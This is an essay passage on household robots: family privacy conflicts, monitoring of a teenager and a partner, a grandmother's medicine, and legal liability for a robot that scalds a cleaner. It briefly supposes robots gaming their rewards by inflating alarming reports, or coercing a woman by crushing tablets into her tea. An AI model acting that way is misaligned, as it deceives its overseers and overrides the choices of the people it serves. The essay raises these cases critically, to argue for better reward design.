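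The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that private spheres can also lead to one result when everyone would prefer another. Suppose the robot has only enough charge left to tidy one bedroom. The grandmother would rather it tidied neither, but she would choose her room over the teenager's because she thinks a boy should clean his own. The teenager wants it to tidy one of them, ideally hers, because she trips over things. She keeps the robot out of her room and he lets it into his, so it tidies his room, although both of them would rather it tidied hers. In a family this is a small problem, because they can talk, and she can let the robot in if he promises to clean up after himself.

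### A vote on a closed door

Suppose the parents and the teenager vote on what the robot should do when his door is closed. It can enter without knocking, knock and wait for an answer, or skip the room.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parent A | Enter | Knock | Skip |
| Parent B | Knock | Skip | Enter |
| Teenager | Skip | Enter | Knock |

The teenager ranks knocking last because he would rather the robot come and go quietly than have to take off his headphones to answer it.

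Parent A and the teenager prefer entering to knocking, both parents prefer knocking to skipping, and parent B and the teenager prefer skipping to entering. Each option loses to another by two votes to one, so majority rule gives no answer. The French mathematician Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785. Awarding two points for a first choice and one for a second doesn't help, since every option then gets three points.

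The family could vote on two options first and then put the winner against the third, but the option left out of the first vote would always win. If the first vote were between enter and knock, for example, skip would win. If the robot's app put the questions in a fixed order, the app's designer would in effect choose the outcome. A fourth voter could break the deadlock. If the grandmother ranked the options as parent B does, knocking would win on points, but the decision would depend on the person who has the least to do with that door.

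The teenager's claim to his room is a better basis for deciding. The robot might film him half dressed, whereas keeping it out only leaves his parents with an untidy floor behind a closed door. The house is theirs and they are responsible for him, which gives them good reason to look in themselves, but not to send in a company's cameras. The robot should skip his room during ordinary tidying, and he can bring out his own laundry.

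His claim has limits. If there is smoke, the robot should go in. If old food attracts mice, the whole family is affected, so his parents can make him either clean the room himself or let the robot do it. The claim also grows with age. The three-year-old has no comparable claim to a closed door, because an adult needs to know what she is doing.

The same reasoning suggests that the law and the maker can rule out serious harm whatever the owner says, and that each person can decide about their own room and recordings as far as they are able. The owners can settle routine matters in shared rooms, such as when the robot vacuums, after listening to everyone else. A household vote works best when nobody has much more at stake than the others.

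### Watching the teenager

The parents suspect that their son is taking drugs. They tell the robot to search his bin, note who visits and report what he says on the phone.

If the owners decide, the robot obeys the parents. A household vote would go against their fifteen-year-old son two to one, and many legal systems give parents a lot of freedom in how they supervise a child his age. Only a limit set by the maker, or his own claim to a private life, would protect him. His parents still have a serious argument, because drugs could kill him and they may have no better way to find out whether he is using them.

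That argument justifies less monitoring than his parents asked for. The robot can call them if he collapses, and can tell them whether he has come home. It has no good reason to report his phone calls, which would also expose friends whose parents never agreed to the monitoring. He should know exactly what the robot reports. Secret monitoring might catch more, but if he discovered it, he would have a reason to hide things and to stop asking his parents for help. *Snitches Get Unplugged*, a 2024 study by Levinson and colleagues that Han and colleagues cite, describes adolescents' privacy concerns about home robots as "relationally situated", so these concerns depend on who might find out as well as on what the robot records.

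Learning from the parents' reactions would make the monitoring worse. If they rated each report and the ratings fed into the reward, the robot would earn little for reporting an uneventful evening and a lot for an alarming report, so it could learn to report every closed door and late phone call. Arnold and Scheutz suggest that a robot may sometimes have to pull back instead of acting in place of the people whose interests are at stake, which here would mean that the parents have to talk to their son.

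### When one partner controls the robot

Suppose the father set up the robot and holds the only owner's account. He tells it to report when the mother goes out, who visits her and what she buys, and to put her car keys in a drawer that only he can open. The New York Times reported in 2018 that abusers were already using internet-connected locks, thermostats and cameras in this way. A robot could also move things and block a doorway.

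Letting the owner decide fails here because the robot would help him control his partner. A vote between the two adults would tie, leaving his settings in place. Some laws cover this behavior. England and Wales, for instance, made controlling or coercive behavior in a relationship a crime in 2015. But each of his orders could be innocent by itself. Couples often share their whereabouts, and a person might ask the robot to put away a partner's keys because they are on the floor.

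A robot that learns norms from the household would make matters worse. It would see the mother ask permission before she went out and learn that this is how the family does things. The father would supply most of the corrections. If the mother was afraid to object, the training data would contain no sign of her disagreement. Training on other families might weaken the pattern, but it would not help the robot detect that this family was in trouble.

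The maker could train a model to detect abuse, but it would sometimes flag innocent people and miss careful abusers. Leaving out the features that abusers need is more reliable. The robot could give every adult in the home an equal account and report on an adult only with that person's continuing agreement. It could also show on its own screen who has been receiving reports, so that the mother wouldn't need the father's phone to find out. She should be able to stop the cameras by hand, although he would notice that they were off and might punish her for it.

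These limits can harm other families, because an alert that lets a husband track his wife could also help find a grandmother who has wandered out at night. The maker could allow such alerts when the person being tracked, or someone with legal authority to decide for her, has agreed to them, and could regularly remind both of them that the alerts are on. These requirements would be a nuisance for the family, but much less harmful than letting every owner track another adult.

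### The grandmother's medicine

The mother in the household has told the robot to make sure her own mother, the children's grandmother, takes her blood pressure tablet every morning, but one morning the grandmother says no.

Her body is her own, so a competent adult in her position could refuse the tablet. Her mild dementia complicates this, but the decision is still hers. She may refuse one morning because she understands that the tablet makes her dizzy, and another morning because she thinks she has already taken it. The robot should tell her what its record shows and ask her again later, but it can't judge whether she is able to decide. Her doctor has to do that, with her and her family.

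If a robot were rewarded for each tablet a woman swallowed, it could learn to crush them into her tea or nag her until she gave in. A sensible reward would count a polite reminder and an accurate report as success, whether or not she took the tablet. The models in RobotValues favored safety by default, so a maker using one of them should also test whether the robot accepts a refusal.

Whether the robot should tell the daughter is a separate question, because the grandmother's health information is also her own. The family and the doctor could agree with her in advance, when she is thinking clearly, which missed tablets the robot will report and to whom. Several missed doses of a medicine that prevents strokes justify a phone call, though one missed vitamin does not, and she may well agree to such calls. If she refuses all reports, her daughter can still check the tablets when she visits her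 room, as she would have done before they had a robot.

### A family with different customs

Suppose a family keeps kosher and has separate dishes for meat and dairy. The robot washes everything together and puts it away in one cupboard. Most raters would consider the job perfectly done, but the robot may have made some of the dishes unusable for the family.

Most of the ways a robot can learn norms would miss this one. Raters are unlikely to know about it, and Wu and Lin's method would leave it out because most people don't follow it. The robot might learn it by watching this family for a few weeks, though it would probably make mistakes first. The easiest solution is for the family to tell the robot about it. The maker should then check that the robot does keep the dishes apart, given what happened when Han and colleagues gave models instructions that went against their defaults.

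A maker has no reason to refuse a request like this, because following it harms nobody. It should put the family's customs ahead of its own defaults, even when its staff find those customs odd, and it should ask about them during setup instead of guessing from the family's country or surname.

Other customs place a burden on one person. In some families the girls clear the table while the boys stay seated. If the parents tell the robot to bring the dirty plates to their daughter and never to their son, it would be following the family's own custom, and she may not mind. Parents can assign chores as they see fit, and a maker that overruled them would be imposing its own views on family life. But the robot doesn't have to take part in every custom. The family bought it to do chores like this, so it could carry the plates to the dishwasher itself.

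## Who is responsible and who pays

A robot's behavior comes partly from the family's instructions and habits, and partly from the maker's reward function, the raters' labels and recordings from thousands of other homes. When the robot hurts somebody, each person involved can plausibly argue that someone else's mistake caused the injury.

People can be responsible for a harm in three senses. They may be to blame because they did something wrong that led to it, they may have a duty to explain what happened and why, or they may have to pay for the loss. A driver who runs a red light and hits a cyclist is responsible in all three senses. But a delivery company has to compensate a pedestrian its driver hits even if its managers did nothing wrong, and a surgeon whose patient dies despite good care owes the family an explanation but no money.

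### The responsibility gap

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that learning machines can leave nobody to blame. One of his examples is an imaginary successor to AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that adjusts its walk to save battery power. It finds that galloping uses less energy, gallops around the apartment and injures a small child. Nobody told it to gallop. The argument runs:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen to act differently.
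2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has this control. The manual tells users what the machine will do, so they answer for its normal operation and the maker answers for faults.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules as it works, and nobody can read those rules or predict everything it will do.
4. Neither the maker nor the user therefore has control over a harmful act that the machine has learned.
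5. It is therefore unjust to hold either of them responsible for that act.

Matthias illustrates the second step with a candle. The user is responsible if it burns the house down in normal use, and the maker is responsible if it explodes. He thinks reinforcement learning makes the third step especially strong. A system that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so its designers must permit them instead of removing them before sale.

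The third step applies better to a robot that learns continuously in one home than to most robots of 2026. When a maker retrains the policy in batches, as in RECAP, its engineers can test each new version in a thousand mock kitchens before deciding whether to release it. This gives them a good deal of control over the robot's behavior, though less than a programmer has over a dishwasher's.

The fourth step has a bigger problem. It concludes that nobody had enough control to be responsible because nobody could predict the particular act. A man who drives home drunk can't predict whom he will hit, or whether he will hit anyone, but people still blame him if he does, because he knew what kind of harm he was risking.

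Courts often reason the same way. In 1963 Britain's House of Lords ruled on a case in which workmen had left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The judges held that he could recover damages because anyone could foresee that a child might burn himself on a lamp, even though nobody could have foreseen the explosion.

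Matthias anticipated part of this reply in a footnote, where he wrote that statistics on how often a machine performs well can't settle who is responsible, because they don't guarantee that it won't make errors. He is right that they guarantee nothing, but people can be blamed for taking a risk even if they weren't certain of the result. A company that knows its robots spill hot liquid once in 10,000 attempts knows enough to keep them away from people while they handle it.

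Makers also choose what their robots learn from. Bharadhwaj describes a robot that is rewarded for putting a cup of water in the right place but may still spill the water over nearby electronics. People chose that reward, and people decide whether the robot may try new movements in an occupied kitchen and whether an update goes to a hundred homes first or to all 10,000 at once. They know that the robot will sometimes fail, so they can be at fault if they decide badly.

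Matthias concedes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning elevator without warning people of its dangers. He calls this "a different point", but it is the main point for household robots.

Matthias is still right in one case. If the maker penalized every risky movement it could think of, tested the policy in thousands of kitchens and released it gradually, and the robot still burned someone, then perhaps nobody did wrong. But blameless accidents happened long before machines could learn. Matthias describes a remote-controlled rover that falls into a hole during a sandstorm on Mars, where nobody is at fault and society bears the cost. In 1976 the philosopher Bernard Williams wrote about a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel terrible in a way that a bystander won't, and people would think less of him if he didn't. The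 makers and owners of a robot may likewise owe an injured person an apology and practical help, even when nobody can fairly blame them.

Blame can also be hard to place because a large company divides the work among many people, whether or not the robot learns. For example, an engineer might set the reward, a rater might overlook a near miss, and a manager might bring the release forward by a week. Each contributes a little to an accident and knows little about what the others did. The company can reduce this problem by naming one person who must approve each release and has the power to stop it.

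Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, but a person or company can owe compensation without having controlled the robot. That duty can rest on who profits from the robot, who is best able to make it safer, or who can spread the cost across many customers. All three point mainly to the maker.

### Writing down what the robot is trained to do

A person injured by a home robot may want an explanation as much as money. In 2022 Thomas Krendl Gilbert and colleagues proposed Reward Reports, documents in which the makers of a reinforcement learning system describe its purpose, the reward it optimizes and why they chose that reward, the people it affects, its known failures and how they test the system. The makers also state in advance what would trigger a review, and they log each change to the reward and any unexpected behavior they discover.

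For the family's robot, one entry might record that engineers halved the penalty for working near a hot stove because robots were spending too long waiting for people to leave the kitchen. If someone was burned a month later, she could find out who approved the change, what they expected and which warning signs they had agreed to watch for. Bharadhwaj's specification sheet, which gives audit results for each task, would help her decide whether to let a robot near the stove, but it wouldn't explain why the engineers changed the penalty.

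A Reward Report describes the reward used to train a robot, not the policy the robot learned. Two training runs with the same reward can produce robots that handle a pan differently, so the report can't explain why a robot made a particular movement. Reward Reports are also voluntary, and a company's lawyers may advise engineers to write as little as possible in case an opposing party uses the report in court. Makers would have more reason to keep honest records if missing records also counted against them.

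### A hot pan

Suppose the example household lives in Germany and bought its robot new in January 2027. In March the maker installs a new policy, and the robot starts dragging pans by the handle because this is faster than lifting them, as it did before. The robot also adapts to the family's corrections. The father is tired of it stopping whenever someone stands nearby, so he tells it to carry on each time, and over two months it stops less and less.

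In May the mother tells the robot to clear the kitchen quickly. She normally docks it when the cleaner comes, but this time she forgets. The cleaner, who is self-employed, is wiping the counter beside the stove, and the dog is at her feet. The robot reaches past her, drags a frying pan forward and tips hot oil over her arm and the dog's back. The cleaner needs a skin graft and can't work for eight weeks.

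### The cleaner's claim in the European Union

Her best claim is against the maker, under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which replaces a law from 1985. She must prove that the robot was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. Anyone harmed by a defective product can claim, so she can do so even though she never accepted the maker's terms, and the maker can't use those terms to limit what it owes her. If the maker is outside the EU, she can claim from the company that imported the robot.

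The Directive counts software as a product, whether it runs on the robot or on a remote server. If the maker had bought a defective VLA from another company, she could claim the full amount from either company.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Courts must consider the effect of any ability to learn after sale, and a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" that then causes harm. In Matthias's argument, unpredictability excused the maker, but here it supports holding the maker liable. A warning in the manual about hot pans wouldn't be enough to make a dangerous robot safe. Courts must also allow for foreseeable misuse, including lapses in concentration, such as when a parent forgets to dock the robot.

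A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it sold the product. It loses this defense if the defect comes from software under its control, and it keeps control as long as it can send updates. The March policy falls under this rule. The maker could argue that the father's corrections were outside its control, but it built the robot to learn from them, and the European Parliament and Council mention machine-learning algorithms among the things manufacturers remain liable for.

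An injured cleaner would have little chance of proving a defect in a robot controlled by billions of numbers, so the Directive helps her in several ways. Once she has made her claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence in a form she can understand, while protecting trade secrets. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the robot was defective. It also presumes this if the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. The Directive's example of such a malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes. A robot tipping hot oil over a person is similar, although the maker might argue that the cleaner had bumped the pan.

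If the case is still too technical for her to prove, she only has to show that a defect was likely and, if the cause of her burn is also in doubt, that the defect likely caused it. She doesn't have to explain how the policy works. The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

The maker would probably also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available. This defense depends on the best knowledge anyone had, not on what the maker knew, and it covers the whole period in which the maker controlled the robot. Published tests had already found that robot models put people in danger around heat, and the maker had two months of recordings from the new policy. If other robots had dragged pans across the edges of stoves in April, it would be hard to argue that nobody could have discovered the defect by May.

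| Loss | Covered by the Directive? |
| --- | --- |
| The cleaner's treatment and lost income | Yes |
| Her pain | As far as national law allows |
| Lasting fear of robots | Yes, if it is a medically recognized injury to her mental health |
| Her phone, which she uses for work and privately | Yes |
| A steam cleaner she uses only for work | No |
| The dog's vet bill | Yes, as damage to the family's property; national law sets the amount |
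| The robot's scorched hand | No; the family needs a warranty |
| A leaked video of the accident | No; she would rely on data protection law |

The 1985 law made people pay the first 500 euros of property damage themselves. That threshold disappears (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*), so the family can claim for a modest vet bill. The cleaner generally has three years to sue after she learns of the damage, the defect and who is liable. Nobody can start a claim more than ten years after the robot went on sale, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

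### Late laws and a withdrawn one

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. In August, the law firm Reed Smith's survey *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve more countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no public progress. Germany has since passed its law and published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky. Austria had finished consulting on a draft but still had no government bill in parliament on 4 December.

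If the family lived in a country that missed the deadline, the cleaner could not rely directly on the Directive against the maker, because directives bind governments, not private companies. Judges would interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as they could. She might also be able to claim against the state for acting too late.

National versions of the Directive also differ slightly. Reed Smith notes that Finland is keeping its rule that makers are liable even for defects nobody could have discovered, while Germany is keeping the defense that excuses makers of most products from liability for such defects. Finland and Sweden also propose making it easier for claimants to use the presumption that helps them in technical cases, and courts may have to decide whether the Directive allows this.

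The new rules cover products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. If the family had bought the robot the summer before, the 1985 rules would apply. But the Directive treats a substantially modified product as new to the market, even if the modification came from an update or continuous learning. An older robot that learned to cook might therefore come under the new rules, though courts have not yet tested this.

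A second EU law, the AI Liability Directive, would have dealt with claims based on fault. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would have made it easier to get evidence about high-risk AI systems and to prove that someone's carelessness had caused what a system did. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law, while the center-right argued that the EU's AI Act was enough, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

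The withdrawal makes little difference to the cleaner, because her claim against the maker doesn't depend on fault. It matters more for harms that the product rules don't cover, such as discrimination or purely financial loss. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes a further worry about AI systems that cause harm during testing, before they are on the market. The product rules probably do cover a robot on free trial in a family's home, because they also apply to a product's first use in the course of business, even if nobody pays for it.

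### The same burn in the United States

American injury claims mostly fall under state law, and the cleaner could sue for negligence, product liability or both. For negligence, she has to show that the maker failed to take reasonable care. In 1947 Judge Learned Hand suggested that a party is careless if:

cost of a precaution < probability of harm without it × size of the loss

Suppose the maker could have caught the pan-dragging with kitchen tests costing $200,000. Without those tests, the new policy causes one burn a year in every 2,000 homes, and each burn costs $100,000. The expected loss is only $50 a year per home, but it is $500,000 a year across 10,000 homes, so the maker should have run the tests.

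In a product liability claim over the robot's design, many states expect the injured person to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. Retraining could help the cleaner because the maker already had an alternative in February's policy. If that policy did the same chores by lifting pans, the maker can hardly argue that lifting them was impractical. American courts generally don't accept a repair made after an accident as proof of a defect, since that would discourage repairs, but that rule doesn't cover February's policy, which came before the accident.

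Whether software alone counts as a product is less settled in the United States than in Europe. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims go ahead against the company behind Character.AI, a chatbot app, after a fourteen-year-old's suicide, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. The cleaner's case is easier because the robot that burned her is a physical object.

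In another Florida case, a jury in August 2025 found Tesla one third responsible for a death caused by a driver who was using its Autopilot system and had looked down for his dropped phone. Compensation came to $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. A maker can therefore be liable even when the user was careless. But in many states, unlike in Europe, the cleaner could recover from the maker only the maker's share of the compensation. Evidence that the maker had ignored warnings from its own safety staff could also lead to punitive damages.

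Since January 2026, California has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants therefore can't avoid liability just by citing the responsibility gap, though they can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable or what caused it.

U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced a bill in September 2025 that would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over them in federal court. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators of both parties later sought to hold the makers and users of advanced AI liable, including under criminal law. That proposal responds to cyberattacks, so it might do little for someone burned by a home robot.

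### China's approach

China's Civil Code makes producers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and the injured person can claim from the seller instead. A producer that discovers a defect after sale must warn people or recall the product. If it knows of a defect, fails to act effectively, and someone dies or is seriously injured, it may also owe punitive damages. These rules suit robots whose maker monitors the whole fleet.

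They don't specify how to treat learning after sale. In a case reported in January 2026, the Hangzhou Internet Court treated a chatbot as a service, not a product, so a user who had received false information had to prove fault. A robot is plainly a product, but its maker might argue that the cloud-based policy controlling it is a service.

A commentary in People's Daily Overseas Edition calls for questions of responsibility to be settled before robots are common in homes. Its examples include a robot that fails to report an old person's fall and one that delays help by misjudging a situation. It also suggests leasing, insurance and subsidies for pilot projects, to lower companies' trial-and-error costs. The commentary is an opinion piece and does not state the law.

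### What the parents did

The mother's instruction was only slightly careless. "Quickly" is an ordinary word, and she had no reason to think it would make the robot drag a pan of oil. Forgetting to dock the robot was a little worse, since she knew why the family had that rule.

The father is more to blame. He saw that the robot stopped near people and taught it not to, and he could have guessed that it stopped for safety. But the maker let him do it. Families will always correct a robot for being slow, so the maker should make stopping near people with hot or sharp objects a limit that household feedback can't change.

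Suppose the cleaner's losses are 40,000 euros and a German court puts the parents' share at 20%. The maker still owes her the full amount, because under the Directive someone else's carelessness doesn't reduce what the maker owes an injured person. The maker can then try to recover 8,000 euros from the parents under national law. But the parents' fault can reduce their own claim, so for a vet bill of 2,400 euros they might receive only 1,920.

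Fault by someone the injured person is responsible for can also reduce a claim. If the fifteen-year-old had taught the robot to swing pans at the dog for fun, he would be more to blame than anyone else, and his parents might recover only part of the vet bill, or perhaps none of it.

Skipped updates are harder to judge. If the maker had offered a fix for pan-dragging in April and the parents had ignored it for a month, the parents would share the blame. An owner who negligently fails to install a safety update can lose some or all of the compensation for their own injuries, and the maker isn't liable for the lack of an update it supplied. The maker would still be liable to the cleaner if its March policy was already defective.

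But an update made the robot dangerous in the first place. A family that has watched one version work safely for six months has some reason to be wary of the next. Makers could help by separating safety fixes from new abilities, so that people can accept the fixes without the abilities. Owners who then refuse a clearly labeled safety fix would have little excuse.

### Robots and dogs

People have lived for thousands of years with animals that learn, act on their own and sometimes hurt someone. Roman law let an animal's owner either pay for the damage it did or hand over the animal. German law today makes the keeper of a pet pay for the harm it does, even if the keeper was careful. In much of the United States, owners are liable without fault if they knew their animal was dangerous, and some states drop that condition for dog bites. China also holds keepers liable without fault, with exceptions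 if the victim was mainly to blame.

If the scalded dog had bitten the cleaner, the parents would owe her for the bite even if they had done nothing wrong, but they owe her for the burn only if they were careless. It seems odd that the law is stricter about the family's frightened dog than about its robot. In 2009 Enrique Schaerer and colleagues proposed using the law on animals as a model for robots.

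The comparison with animals shows that victims can be compensated even when behavior is unpredictable. Keepers can't predict everything an animal does, but they pay because they chose to bring it into other people's lives and benefit from having it.

The comparison with dogs is less useful for deciding who should pay. A dog's keeper trains it, holds the leash and can usually see trouble coming, while the breeder has no control after the sale. A robot's manufacturer can change its behavior every month, so for most purposes the manufacturer is in the keeper's position. European law already requires manufacturers to pay even when they are not at fault.

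Strict liability for owners would still help injured people when the robot's maker has gone bankrupt, as a young robotics company easily might. A cleaner hurt by the robot, for example, could claim compensation from the parents who own it. If lawmakers want this protection, they should combine it with insurance. Otherwise, a family could lose its savings over a fault in software it could not read or test.

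### Making the robot pay

In 2016 a draft report for a committee of the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons", with a duty to make good any damage they caused. Parliament asked the Commission in 2017 to consider the idea. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against it in 2018, and in 2020 Parliament concluded that AI systems didn't need legal personality.

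Supporters could point out that companies are legal persons too, though they have no feelings and can't go to prison. But a company has money to pay with, while the family's robot has none unless someone gives it a fund or buys it insurance. The law can require that without making the robot a legal person.

Another reason lawmakers were right to drop the idea of making robots legal persons is that makers might use it to avoid liability. In a New York case from 1966, a taxi owner had divided a fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. When a cab injured a pedestrian, the company that owned it had almost nothing else to pay with. If each robot were its own legal person, its maker could keep the profits and leave the cleaner to sue a robot with only a small fund.

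### Insurance

An insurer can pay the cleaner quickly while the companies argue about fault. Many families have liability insurance that covers accidents they cause at home through carelessness, but it may not cover a learning robot or injuries to people who work for them. If the cleaner were the parents' employee, German statutory accident insurance would pay for her treatment and largely protect the parents from her claim. Because she is self-employed, it covers her only if she has arranged it.

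Robots are awkward to insure because their failures can come together. Take 10,000 robots that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a 50,000-euro injury:

expected cost = 10,000 × 0.001 × 50,000 = 500,000 euros a year, or 50 euros per robot

If the accidents are independent, the insurer can expect about ten a year and will rarely see more than twenty. Suppose instead that there is a 1% chance each year of a bad update that causes 1,000 such injuries. The expected cost is the same, but in the bad year the insurer needs 50 million euros at once. It will charge more than 50 euros per robot to keep that much capital available, or refuse to cover injuries from updates.

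Past claims are also a weak guide to setting premiums, because a robot may behave differently under each new control policy. Insurers could charge less to makers that release updates to a few homes first, keep stopping distances fixed and share their records of near misses. Reed Smith advises companies to check whether their insurance covers the newer risks under the Directive, such as software faults and psychological injury.

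Britain's 2018 law on automated vehicles is a useful model for household robots. When a car causes a crash while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, including the manufacturer. The insurer can limit its cover for owners who fail to install software updates they should know are critical to safety. Under a similar arrangement for robots, the cleaner would get her money in weeks, and the companies' lawyers would argue about the father's corrections.

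### The price of a dog and a teapot

Suppose the pan also knocked over and broke a teapot that the grandmother's late husband gave her. A similar one would cost 15 euros at a flea market. Under German law, she would generally receive that price and nothing for the teapot's sentimental value. China's Civil Code allows compensation for serious distress over an object of personal significance, but only if someone destroyed it deliberately or through gross negligence.

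The law treats the dog somewhat better. German law no longer classifies animals as things, and it can require payment for veterinary treatment that costs well over the animal's market value. American courts have traditionally awarded the market value, which may be close to zero for an old mixed-breed dog, though some also let owners recover reasonable vet bills. Tennessee lets owners claim up to $5,000 for the loss of a pet's companionship in certain cases of wrongful death.

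Texas courts may award sentimental value for a lost heirloom, but in 2013 the state's Supreme Court refused to do the same for a dog that an animal shelter had put down by mistake. An owner might therefore recover more for an heirloom teapot than for a dog. The court worried that larger awards would make pet care more expensive. That is a fair concern about vets and shelters, but it is a weaker reason to protect the maker of a robot that knocks things over.

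These prices would be a bad basis for training. If treating the burned dog costs 2,400 euros and replacing it costs 300, a maker that matched its penalties to its legal bills would penalize the robot eight times more for injuring the dog than for killing it. It would also train the robot to treat the teapot like any other 15-euro pot. Although the law has to put a figure on a loss after it has happened, a maker can and should choose a much higher penalty beforehand.

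### The records the cleaner would need

The cleaner saw a robot arm and then felt the oil. Almost everything else she needs to know is stored in the robot or on the maker's servers.

| Record | What it could show |
| --- | --- |
| Camera images, arm positions and forces from the minute before the burn | Whether the robot had detected her, the dog and the heat |
| The policy version and its installation date | Whether March's update introduced the dragging |
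| Changes learned in this home, and whose corrections led to them | How far the father's habit contributed |
| The instruction and who gave it | What the mother asked for |
| Remote connections | Whether an operator was steering |
| Actions blocked or allowed by the safety software | Whether the shield failed or was switched off |
| Similar incidents in other homes | Whether the maker could have known by May |
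| The Reward Report, if there is one | Why dragging scored better than lifting |

The maker should also keep a working copy of every policy it has installed. Experts could then run the versions from before and after the update on the recorded scene in a simulator. One run proves little because policies are partly random. But if February's policy never dragged the pan in 1,000 runs and March's dragged it in 300, the cleaner would have strong evidence that the update was at fault.

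A self-employed cleaner needs someone to secure these records early, because a robot may overwrite its video within hours. In the Florida crash case, Tesla said it could not find key data from the car, but an expert working for the victims recovered it from the car's own computer. The cleaner is unlikely to have such an expert.

European law gives the cleaner limited help if the robot's maker kept no recordings, because a court can order the maker to disclose only the evidence it has. Missing logs lead to a presumption that the robot was defective only if a law required the robot to keep them. The EU's Machinery Regulation requires certain records of safety software, but it may not cover every household robot. Where no law requires logs, a maker that records little could be safer in court than one that keeps careful logs, although the cleaner could still argue that the case is too technical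 for her to prove in the usual way.

Keeping every recording would solve that problem but leave everyone with less privacy. The robot could instead overwrite its recordings every ten minutes and lock the last ten minutes whenever it hits something hard, spills something hot or hears someone shout "stop". The locked file would stay on the robot, and anyone the robot injured could demand a copy, whether or not they owned it. Neither the mother nor the maker could delete the file, even if it showed that her husband or the company was at fault.
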